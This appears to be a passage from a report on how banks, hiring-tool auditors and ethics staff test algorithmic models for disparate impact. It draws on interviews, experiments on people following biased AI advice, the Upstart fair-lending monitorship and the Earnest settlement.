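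A bank that requires any loss in performance to stay within the margin of error can raise its impact ratio only to 0.77. If it allows a loss of up to two points, it can reach 0.82, and if it requires only that the new model perform at least as well as the old one, it can reach 0.88. A bank that accepts no loss would keep the original model.

Small differences in the wording of the limit matter too. Candidate B is within two percentage points of the original, but it would fail a limit of 2%, because 2% of 0.800 is 0.016. Under the margin-of-error rule, having four times as many test cases would shrink the margin to about 0.003, and even candidate A would fail. A large bank with more data could therefore have fewer acceptable alternatives than a small one.

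Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about had no fixed rule. Some measured performance by AUC, others by accuracy or forecast losses. The staff responsible for a model's performance and those responsible for fair lending had to "hash it out" each time. One vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life" and said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful.

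Another adviser described modellers who rejected alternative models with KS statistics of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40 because the original's was 0.50. The KS statistic measures how well a model separates people who default from people who don't. The adviser pointed out that banks let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, whereas the best of these alternatives would have lost only 2%. This is a good reason not to treat every loss of performance as unacceptable, but a small loss can still be expensive across a large portfolio, and the replacement will also get worse with age.

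### Modellers who can't see the results

At many banks, one team builds the models and another tests them for bias. Only the testers have the demographic data, because the bank doesn't want anyone to build race into a model. Some banks also hide the test results from the modellers. One engineer told Black and colleagues that after a bad result, the testers told the modellers to change the model without showing them what was wrong. The two teams then went back and forth until something worked.

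Several interviewees said this arrangement works badly for complex models, though it may have suited small ones that a team could rebuild easily. The testers need a lot of time just to understand how a complex model works. One adviser said that a bank in effect needs two complete modelling teams. An engineer who had wanted to deal with fairness while building the model, rather than afterwards, left the company partly for this reason.

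The separation comes from a fear of disparate treatment claims. Researchers have developed training methods that use data on race to reduce a disparity, and these generally work better than leaving race out. The finished model does not need an applicant's race. But many lenders believe that using race at any point in a model's development could count as deciding on the basis of race. They worry that trying to avoid one kind of discrimination claim could expose them to another.

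Black and colleagues think that lenders read the law too strictly, but they don't argue the point in the paper. Their interviews show that legal uncertainty affects what banks do. Regulators had not fully approved the newer methods, so a manager who allowed one took a personal and legal risk. Staying with drop-one analysis, which regulators had accepted for years, was safer for the manager but could be less effective for applicants.

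Some banks have found compromises. One gives its modellers a tool that estimates a model's disparate impact without revealing anyone's race. The bank limits how often they can use the tool, because a modeller who ran it 150 times could work out demographic information indirectly. Other banks let a team finish its best-performing model and only then test it for disparate impact.

One engineer's firm also used generative adversarial networks to reduce bias. In this type of method, a second model is typically trained to predict race from the first model's output, and the first is trained to make that prediction harder. The engineer called this "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis but gave no figures.

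### Justifying the gap

If a bank wants to launch a model that still has a disparate impact, its staff often write a justification memo for regulators. According to one adviser, they describe the model, list its variables, and report its performance and test results. They also state whether the team found any viable alternatives and why the bank did or didn't adopt them.

A good memo gives an examiner a record to check. But an engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search, mainly to satisfy the regulator. An examiner reading the memo would have trouble telling such a performance from a serious search, especially if the bank had decided beforehand to accept no loss of accuracy.

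Some firms justify the disparity without looking for another model. One lawyer's bank accepts historical default rates as a sufficient business justification, as long as the model doesn't widen the old gap.

This check can detect a model that overestimates one group's risk, but almost any well-calibrated model will pass it, because its average prediction for each group matches that group's actual default rate. The original credit-card model and all three alternatives could pass, even though their approval rates for Black applicants range from 45% to 53%. The ZIP-code model that Corbett-Davies and Goel described could also pass, although it rejects creditworthy Black applicants because of where they live.

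Another lawyer's firm often didn't test credit models whose inputs were standard credit data. It saw little value in testing them, partly because it was "not sure what we would change." This reasoning is circular, since a bank would learn what it could change by searching for alternatives.

Executives can reject an alternative even after the fair lending team finds one. The lawyer whose firm skipped these tests didn't think regulators expected a bank to "make unprofitable decisions." Fair lending staff therefore spend much of their time trying to persuade colleagues. One lawyer's team used news of other companies' settlements to argue for higher standards. The lawyer also described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

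In theory, banks should need less persuading to search for less discriminatory models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that a firm could be liable if somebody else finds one first. It also cites a newer legal argument that firms should search before anyone complains, because a business need for accurate predictions can't justify one particular model when equally accurate ones exist.

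Bank staff worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits, because an outsider would need the bank's data to build a rival model, and banks don't publish those data. But one bank lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review." Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the federal government withdrew much of this pressure, so some lenders may have cut back on these reviews since then.

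### What New York's bias auditors do

Groves and colleagues interviewed New York City bias auditors between July 2023 and January 2024, the first months of Local Law 144. These auditors never had examiners backing them. Most of those interviewed liked the law's aims but thought it worked poorly. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but has to come before the better ones.

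The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. They offered four kinds of service, and some offered more than one:

| Service | What the client gets |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Help with collecting and managing data before an audit |
| Audit | The calculations and the written report |
| Advice | Guidance on reducing the disparities that the audit finds |
| Certification | Confirmation that someone has carried out an audit properly |

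Interviewees disagreed most about whether one firm could do several jobs, such as auditing and advising, for the same client. Some saw no conflict between the two. One argued that working closely with clients improved audits, because clients needed help managing their data before anyone could audit it. Others thought an independent auditor should only assess the tool and never suggest how to fix it. Two interviewees who gave advice refused to call themselves auditors for this reason. They also said advice paid better than an annual audit.

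In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but New York City's Local Law 144 has no similar ban. Many of the New York auditors already had business relationships with the companies they audited. Some employers had another department do the audit and argued that that department was independent enough.

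An auditor who hopes to sell advice to a client has a reason not to upset them, but may not get usable data without some influence over them. Separating auditing from advising would help only if employers also had to hand over the data.

### Missing data, denial and guesses

The law requires employers to get an audit, but they often don't have the data for it because the vendor that built the tool usually controls the records of how it scored people. Vendors told auditors that the data were sensitive or would reveal how a proprietary system worked, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers caused further delays. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was "our only adversarial" party and that getting the data took an aggressive approach.

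Auditors also said the city gave them little guidance on which records to use. Firms can therefore choose data that make a tool look fairer than it is.

Many clients found it hard to accept a bad result. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the finding. Other clients believed their tools couldn't be biased because they had never collected data on ethnicity or sex. A tool can still be biased without that data, but nobody can measure the bias. The credit-card bank doesn't record race either, and its model still approves the groups at different rates.

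The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors still inferred both from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. If the client made the same assumption about the applicants its tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1 however the tool treated women. Banks also estimate race, but they use a published method whose errors researchers have studied.

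One auditor objected to the calculation that Local Law 144 requires. In traditional disparate impact analysis, reviewers choose the comparison group before they see the data. The law instead uses whichever group the tool selected most often, which may be partly due to luck. The auditor thought this ruined the test's statistical validity. That seems too strong for large groups, where luck matters little, but the criticism is fair for small ones.

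The audits had some benefits inside companies. One auditor said the audits left clients with a single document describing their AI system and gave staff a shared vocabulary for discussing it. Another said employees realized they could have a say in how the company used AI. Job applicants gained less. The second auditor cared about them but didn't think an auditor working for an employer was also obliged to meet their needs.

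### Auditing the organisation as well as the numbers

Some auditors want to examine a company's impact ratios and also how it manages bias. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose 14 criteria for doing this under Local Law 144. They all work for BABL AI, the firm that audited Harver's tool, and have a commercial interest in the approach.

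Eight of the criteria concern the disparate impact analysis. The company has to define the tool, describe its data and explain what it counts as a favourable outcome. Three more concern governance. The company must name someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, define that person's duties, and show that the person has carried them out. The accountable person must also have real influence over changes to the product. The last three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the ways the tool could be biased.

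A risk assessment can change what auditors should measure. Suppose a tool ranks applicants and displays them 20 to a page, and recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. Women might score above the median as often as men but rarely make the first page. An auditor who had only a spreadsheet of scores wouldn't know to compare the shares of women and men on that page, because the scores don't show how recruiters use the display.

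The governance criteria are also useful, but executives could still reject the accountable person's advice, as they can at banks. The framework has no evidence yet that companies meeting its criteria have less biased tools.

BABL AI's criteria leave the testing to the company, as in the Harver audit. Lam and colleagues argue that this arrangement can make an auditor more independent, because people who run a test themselves may be less critical of it. They also say it is more efficient, but accept that direct testing may better guard against rubber-stamping. For hiring tools, direct testing seems preferable where the auditor can get the data. A second auditor could check the first one's work, but an auditor who sees only what the company submits may never learn what it left out.

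They also openly acknowledge the problem of opinion shopping, the accountants' term for when a company looks for an auditor who is likely to pass it. Because companies can do this, an auditing firm with strict standards may lose customers. No body licenses auditors or punishes bad audits, so firms have an incentive to meet only the minimum requirements for independence.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. They found that ethics audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack strong involvement from the people with a stake in the system. The auditors also had to deal with too few staff, poor data systems, ambiguous rules and competing demands from different departments.

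### Ethics staff without examiners

Ethics staff at technology companies and other firms often do similar work that no examiner asks to see. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) was the first systematic study of these staff, based on interviews with 35 practitioners at 10 large companies and a survey of 267 others. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025.

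In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often acting on their own initiative or responding to a public scandal. Some found biases by chance, or started an informal assessment after a casual conversation at work. In studies published since 2023, many more describe regular testing procedures, specialised jobs and software for measuring disparities. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

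Working conditions have improved less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching products. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff, and managers tend to assign engineers to the product instead. The product team usually sets the deadline, so a fairness reviewer may have time for only a superficial check. Start-ups have the least time for this work. Staff often take on work outside their formal roles to keep the reviews going, and many studies link this to burnout. Some colleagues avoid the field and choose projects with more resources.

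Fair lending staff have many of the same arguments with product teams as ethics teams do, but from a stronger position. Every regulated lender that Black and colleagues heard about had some required procedure for reviewing models, whereas an ethics team may first have to persuade a manager that a review should happen.

Many ethics reviewers also lack training. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they had picked. In an earlier study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other variables can carry the same information. Deng and colleagues add that generative AI has made the job harder. Reviewers struggle to say what a fair output is when a model can write almost anything, and they may not know which groups the model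 affects.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Fairness was often given lower priority than deadlines, missing features and the model's overall performance.

Vague instructions make this worse. Boufaied and colleagues quote a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. A developer couldn't test whether a model meets this requirement. Read literally, it might stop a lender from considering income or debt. A usable requirement would name the groups to compare, the measure to use and the largest acceptable gap between groups.

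### How much difference a legal duty makes

Ethics staff often say that regulation is the best way to get their leaders' support. Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all of them, probably because privacy laws have been in force for years. Fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two. An adviser who had seen no regular bias testing in insurance told Black and colleagues that insurers would not do it unless required to. A lawyer added that testing without a legal duty can increase a firm's legal risk, presumably because a bad result becomes evidence against the firm.

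But a law alone may not be enough. Deng and colleagues cite a few studies of finance, human resources and health care, which all have privacy or anti-discrimination laws. Firms in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the right expertise, and the work remained largely improvised. This seems to contradict the account of well-established teams at regulated lenders.

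Much of the difference may be due to routine inspection, which large lenders have faced and most employers have not. Large banks also have more money and decades of experience with risk models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of inspection. But this explanation fits what bank staff said about why they did the work.

### The limits of asking people about their work

These interviews are good evidence of how reviews work and why they go wrong, but they can't show how common each practice is. Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people to get 35 interviews, none of them with anyone from a smaller lender or a state regulator. Most of their interviewees relied on drop-one analysis, but that doesn't mean most banks do. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some of the auditors who had published reports declined. The people who agreed may be unusually committed to the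 work or unusually frustrated by it.

People may also describe their work too favourably or leave out anything that could get their employer into legal trouble. The researchers generally couldn't check the accounts against the banks' models or the auditors' files. When an engineer said one search method worked much better than another, nobody outside the firm could verify how large the difference was.

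The improvement since 2023 is also less certain than it looks, because most of the evidence compares different people in different studies. Vaast's study is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. But this is still their impression, and taking ethics seriously doesn't necessarily make a model's decisions fairer.

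Researchers have rarely watched reviewers at work or given them the same cases to judge, though they could learn more by doing so. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, three observed people in their workplaces, and two were controlled experiments. Interviews leave out the disparities that reviewers missed, because reviewers can only describe how they handled the ones they found.

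## What experiments show about people's ability to notice bias

Researchers can find out what bias people miss by giving them a model already known to be biased. They can then study whether people notice the bias, whether people correct it, and which disparities people think matter. Someone may recognise a bias and still follow the model's advice, or notice a disparity and consider it harmless.

### A warning that changed little

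The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The HR professionals chose whom to hire to add up numbers, and the bankers chose whom to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done the sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose well.

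About a third of the participants worked alone. The others saw grades from one of two models: a "generic" model, which used applicants' sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Afterwards, participants rated the AI's fairness on a four-point scale. The fair model scored 0.03 points higher than the generic one among bankers and 0.14 points higher among HR professionals, but neither difference was statistically significant. A study of this size could miss a small difference, but the researchers had told participants whether the AI was fair before asking them to rate it.

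Participants may have had reasons to doubt that answer. Each saw only one model, so they couldn't compare the two. Leaving out sex and nationality also doesn't guarantee equal results. Still, the ratings suggest that a warning label isn't enough to make professionals see a model as unfair.

The warning didn't make participants more cautious either. They followed the two models at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

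This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Without an AI, they picked a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. With the fair model, that preference disappeared. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says that the generic model turned the preference into a bias against women, but the full report finds a clear reversal only among male participants. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

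The fair model's grades ignored nationality, but German participants who used it were still biased against Italian applicants.

Correcting the generic model could also have cost participants money. Bankers who always followed it would have got back about 120 points for every 100 they lent, compared with 115 if they followed the fair model and about 109 if they decided alone. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Many bank modellers have the same incentive to resist a fairer model that is slightly less accurate.

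### Biased advice about equally good candidates

The University of Washington's experiment had a much larger effect. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited US residents through an online platform and analysed results from 528 of them. Participants read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who were paying attention had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

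Each participant did this four times, once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations. The moderately biased recommendations copied the rates at which real language models had preferred White names, or reversed them. The severely biased ones recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. This table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the White candidates:

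| Recommendations | AI | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They differed significantly only when the bias was severe, by 9 to 15 percentage points.

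The 90% figure is the share of participants who favoured the White candidates, not a selection rate. These participants chose both White candidates and one of the other two. If 90% of participants do this, the selection rate is 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. When the AI is moderately biased towards White candidates for high-status jobs, the ratio is 0.71. Without AI, the ratio for those jobs is almost exactly 1.

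The design partly explains why the effect was so much larger than in the European study. The four good candidates were nearly interchangeable, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's suggestions and could use them to break a tie. Recruiters who see clear differences between candidates might follow the AI less.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article about the same experiment, concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate such biases. The evidence that participants didn't mitigate the biases is stronger than the evidence that they didn't identify them, because the reported survey questions covered whether the recommendations were good and important, not whether they were biased.

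People's stated opinions still differed from their behaviour. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs cut these candidates' chance of being favoured by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias more easily. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

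### Attempts to help

Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to detect unconscious links between race and status. Employers already use such tests in bias training.

Taking the test first made people's choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, for example, the chance of favouring the Black candidates was 13 points higher. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also wasn't limited to cases where the AI's recommendations were biased, so it is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

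Explaining the model may help people notice a bias. Walter (2023) describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which more participants identified an algorithm's bias after reading a simple explanation of the algorithm. Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on hiring recommendations once they noticed a bias towards German or Turkish candidates.

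These results seem to conflict with the European study, where participants had both a warning and a grade for each characteristic, yet followed the generic model as often as the fair one. People who discover a bias for themselves may take it more seriously than people who read about it in the instructions. The participants who noticed the bias may also have been more sceptical of the AI from the start, in which case their scepticism would explain their behaviour better than the discovery does.

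### Why single decisions hide a disparity

A single decision provides very little evidence of bias. In the European study, two applicants could differ in age, education, income, interview score, sex and nationality, so a participant who chose a man could often justify the choice by his income or interview score. A preference of 54% to 46% becomes statistically significant only after about 540 choices between a man and a woman, and each participant made 12 choices in total. The researchers could detect the preference because they had 5,520 choices from people working without AI.

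The moderate bias in the Washington experiment was even harder to notice, because each participant saw it only once and could not have distinguished it from an unbiased judgement about those particular candidates.

Suppose a compliance officer reads the credit-card model's decisions one by one. The model refuses 40% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants, so a refusal is unremarkable in either group. Each refused applicant will also have some weakness, such as a missed payment, that seems to explain the result. After ten decisions from each group, there is about a one in three chance that the Black applicants have done at least as well as the white ones. With 200 from each group, the officer would expect a table like this:

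| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 120 | 90 |
| Refused | 80 | 110 |

A gap this large gives a *z* of 3.0, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The chance that the Black applicants do at least as well as the white ones is now below one in 500. The officer could have read all 400 files without noticing the gap, because few people keep a running count by race.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, and someone who makes only a few dozen decisions a year would learn little from so little data.

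A table can mislead people too. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgements depend on whether they see the make-up of the accepted or the rejected candidates. This happens even when the decision maker doesn't discriminate, and also when they do. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and a firm hires 10% of each. A list of the 80 men and 20 women it hired might look like bias against women, while a list of the 720 men and 180 women it rejected might not. Reviewers need both lists, or the selection rates, to see that the firm treated the groups equally.

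A table also can't show which of the 110 refusals were mistakes. To find out, the officer has to read the individual files, preferably comparing refused Black applicants with approved white applicants who had similar records.

### Which disparities people want reviewed

Reviewers who find many disparities must decide which to investigate first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 500 US adults to make this kind of choice. The disparities came from agents, which are programs that use a language model to make decisions or carry out tasks. The agents played people of different races, gender identities or political views and chose between two actions in everyday situations. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door.

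For each group in a case, 20 agents made the choice. The size of the disparity was the difference between the highest and lowest group shares choosing a given action. The researchers kept only statistically significant disparities and showed participants 306 of them, two at a time. Participants chose which of the two should have priority for an AI-bias review, making 8,010 choices in total.

The size of a disparity predicted priority weakly for political views (a correlation of 0.26) and hardly at all for race (0.04) or gender (0.06). People may still take size into account, because with 20 agents per group only fairly large gaps are statistically significant, so participants never had to compare a large gap with a trivial one.

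Participants gave more priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases where every agent in a group made the same choice. These two factors, together with the size of the disparity, the type of group and how common the situation was, explained 30% of the variation in priority. The area of life, such as shopping or childcare, explained only 6%.

When different participants judged the same pair of cases, they chose the same one 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices were more informative, with 70 cases ranking clearly high or low, compared with about 17 expected if the choices had been random. If a company asked only one or two people to rank its disparities, the ranking would mostly reflect those people's individual views.

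The written explanations suggest why size mattered so little. Participants often read a disparity as a claim about real people and judged whether it was believable. Some objected to the siren case because it portrayed women as fearful, but another participant thought it "definitely fits". When male characters called caregivers more often than female ones, one person found the result suspicious because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure", and might not have questioned a model that reproduced that stereotype.

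Participants responded somewhat differently to race. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their explanations of race cases, compared with 7% for gender and 5% for political views. They may have thought race should make no difference at all and so objected to even small gaps, which could explain why they didn't give larger gaps more priority. They gave gender cases the lowest priority overall, even though the agents repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as unusually private. People may therefore notice bias that matches a stereotype more easily when they already consider the stereotype offensive than when they think it is true.

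The rankings measure what this group of Americans found concerning, not which cases would do the most harm. The agents also played invented people, so no real person lost a job or a loan.

### Criteria from the people affected

People subject to a model's decisions may want to measure something reviewers haven't considered. For *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues worked with 18 people who had no AI training, most of whom had been approved for a loan. The participants examined a simple model that classified people as good or bad credit risks, using a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records.

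Participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight existing measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could calculate. Participants could use an existing measure, combine several or write a new one, and they set their own limits on how much unfairness to accept. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

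Participants produced criteria for both the model's results and how it reached them. One participant wanted to know how often the model correctly approved foreign workers who had good credit despite past late payments. This is a true positive rate for a much narrower group than most audits examine. With only about 200 records set aside for testing, that group could contain too few people for a reliable estimate.

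The software also let participants set rules about the model's inputs, for example that sex must not affect the result, or that credit history must count for more than being a foreign worker. A bank that adopted only such rules could miss a gap like the one in the credit-card model.

The study shows that people without technical training can specify measurable criteria with help. It can't show which criteria the public prefers, because it had only 18 participants, who were recruited through a university's channels and had an average age of 31. The researchers' explanations of existing measures may also have influenced what participants asked for.

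### Applying the results to professional reviewers

None of these experiments tested compliance staff or professional auditors. The European participants were professionals, but they chose applicants rather than checking a model. The other three groups were mostly members of the public. In the Washington experiment, hiring experience didn't predict how people responded to biased advice, but probably few participants were full-time recruiters.

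The results on following advice apply most directly to recruiters and loan officers who approve a model's recommendations one at a time. An employer shouldn't count their approval as a fairness review. People who check individual decisions that software has flagged for possible bias have some of the same difficulties, but they know to look for bias. The Washington participants didn't know to do this, because the researchers had told them that the study was about efficiency and whether AI agreed with people.

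An auditor who calculates impact ratios for thousands of applicants doesn't have to notice a pattern while reading files. But auditors and compliance staff still use judgement when they choose a criterion, decide which gaps to pursue or accept an explanation. Like the crowd, they might be more lenient towards a disparity that matches their expectations. For example, a bank's reviewers could be too quick to accept lower approval rates for a group they already believe defaults more often.

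Researchers could test how well professional reviewers notice bias by giving them sets of decision records that are identical except for a disparity added to some sets. They could then count how many reviewers find the disparity, and vary whether it matches a common stereotype. They could also measure how much a table of the decisions by group helps by giving it to some reviewers and the individual files to others.

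## What regulators, courts and settlements have done about flagged disparities

After a reviewer flags a disparity, the company can change the model, defend it or carry on as before. The public rarely learns which it chose, because bank examinations are confidential and many disputes end before a court rules. The most detailed public account comes from Upstart, an online lender that let outsiders test its model and publish the results.

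### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart's model predicts whether applicants for consumer loans will default or repay early. The company launched in 2014 with a model that used unconventional data, including applicants' education, which it said would help people with short credit histories. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that borrowers from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, would test the model as an independent monitor. No court had ordered this, and Upstart could reject the monitor's recommendations.

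Before the tests began, Upstart switched its model from grouping colleges by their entrants' average admissions test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the income figures for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. For example, graduates of minority-serving colleges might earn $40,000 on average, and graduates of other colleges $50,000. The model would then treat a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average.

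### What the monitor found

The monitor first looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that improve the model's predictions only or mainly because they correlate with a protected attribute. It found none for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor saw no evidence that this was why they improved the model's predictions. The monitor tested inputs one at a time, so it could have missed a combination that revealed race.

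The monitor then compared approval rates. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), it flagged any group whose rate was less than 0.90 times that of the comparison group, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants fell below it, in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. The public version of the report omits the exact ratios. The monitor said that this did not prove a violation, and that in its experience it was not unusual for a credit model to show such a gap for at least one group.

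It assumed that Upstart could justify the model as a predictor of default and early repayment, and went on to search for a less discriminatory alternative. Most of the candidates were too inaccurate or didn't reduce the disparity. Two were worth a closer look:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
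| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have brought it more revenue at first. The banks and investors would have borne the losses and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

### The disagreement over accuracy

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended a rule that, in future updates, Upstart would adopt a fairer model if that model's error fell within the range Upstart could expect from its existing model, but Upstart refused.

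The two sides were measuring different things. Upstart estimates a model's error by splitting its loan data into equal parts, or folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. The monitor published only summary figures, so the numbers below are invented to match them:

| Fold | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
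|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 530 | 535 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |

The existing model's error varies a lot between folds, and the standard error of its average is 10 points. The monitor concluded that Upstart had already accepted any average error from about 490 to 510 when it chose this model, so an alternative with an average error of 504.8 should serve its business equally well. Upstart compared the two models fold by fold. The alternative has a higher error in every fold, and the average difference is about 13 times its own standard error, so chance can't explain it.

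Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, for the same reason that matched-input tests compare pairs. But a real difference can still be too small to matter, as the monitor argued. In one experiment, the monitor trained a simpler pair of models on older loans. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. Model 2 was also practically identical to Upstart's model at predicting default alone.

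The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the acceptable range depends on how much testing a company does. With 15 folds, the range would have shrunk from 10 points to about five, and Model 2 would have barely passed. Upstart also typically updates its model for an improvement of a single point, which suggests that 4.8 points mattered to the company. The profit estimates are probably closer to what a court would want to know, but they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor found signs that the model overpredicted default.

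Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, were still at an impasse in March 2024, when the monitor published its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. Upstart argued that it can't give up accuracy as easily as a bank can, because it sells accuracy to investors. The monitor replied that developers tune the original model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will usually score slightly worse. It argued that a company that insists on equal performance will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing." Both sides accepted that a court might have agreed with Upstart.

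Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It tests for disparities before every update and searches for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90. It also limits how far inputs that measure time can reveal an applicant's age. But because of the cost, it planned to use its most powerful method of reducing disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor didn't verify Upstart's claim that its stricter rule on accuracy can still produce substantial improvements. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes a statement in which the company called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities."

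Three years of testing by well-qualified outsiders improved Upstart's procedures, but there is no public evidence that more Black applicants got loans as a result.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to end an investigation. Earnest denied breaking any law, and no court tested the allegations set out in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

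Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before Earnest considered their ability to repay.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until 2018, staff could override the refinancing model, with no written policy on when to do so. Earnest then designed another model partly to replicate the earlier decisions. Company policy required written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any. Some rejected applicants got the wrong explanation because the real reason wasn't on the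 drop-down menu that staff used.

The settlement requires Earnest to:

- test its lending models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, settings, dates of use and test results
- keep a record of each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any later default
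- review decisions in which staff use their own judgement
- stop using the college default rate and the college's rank
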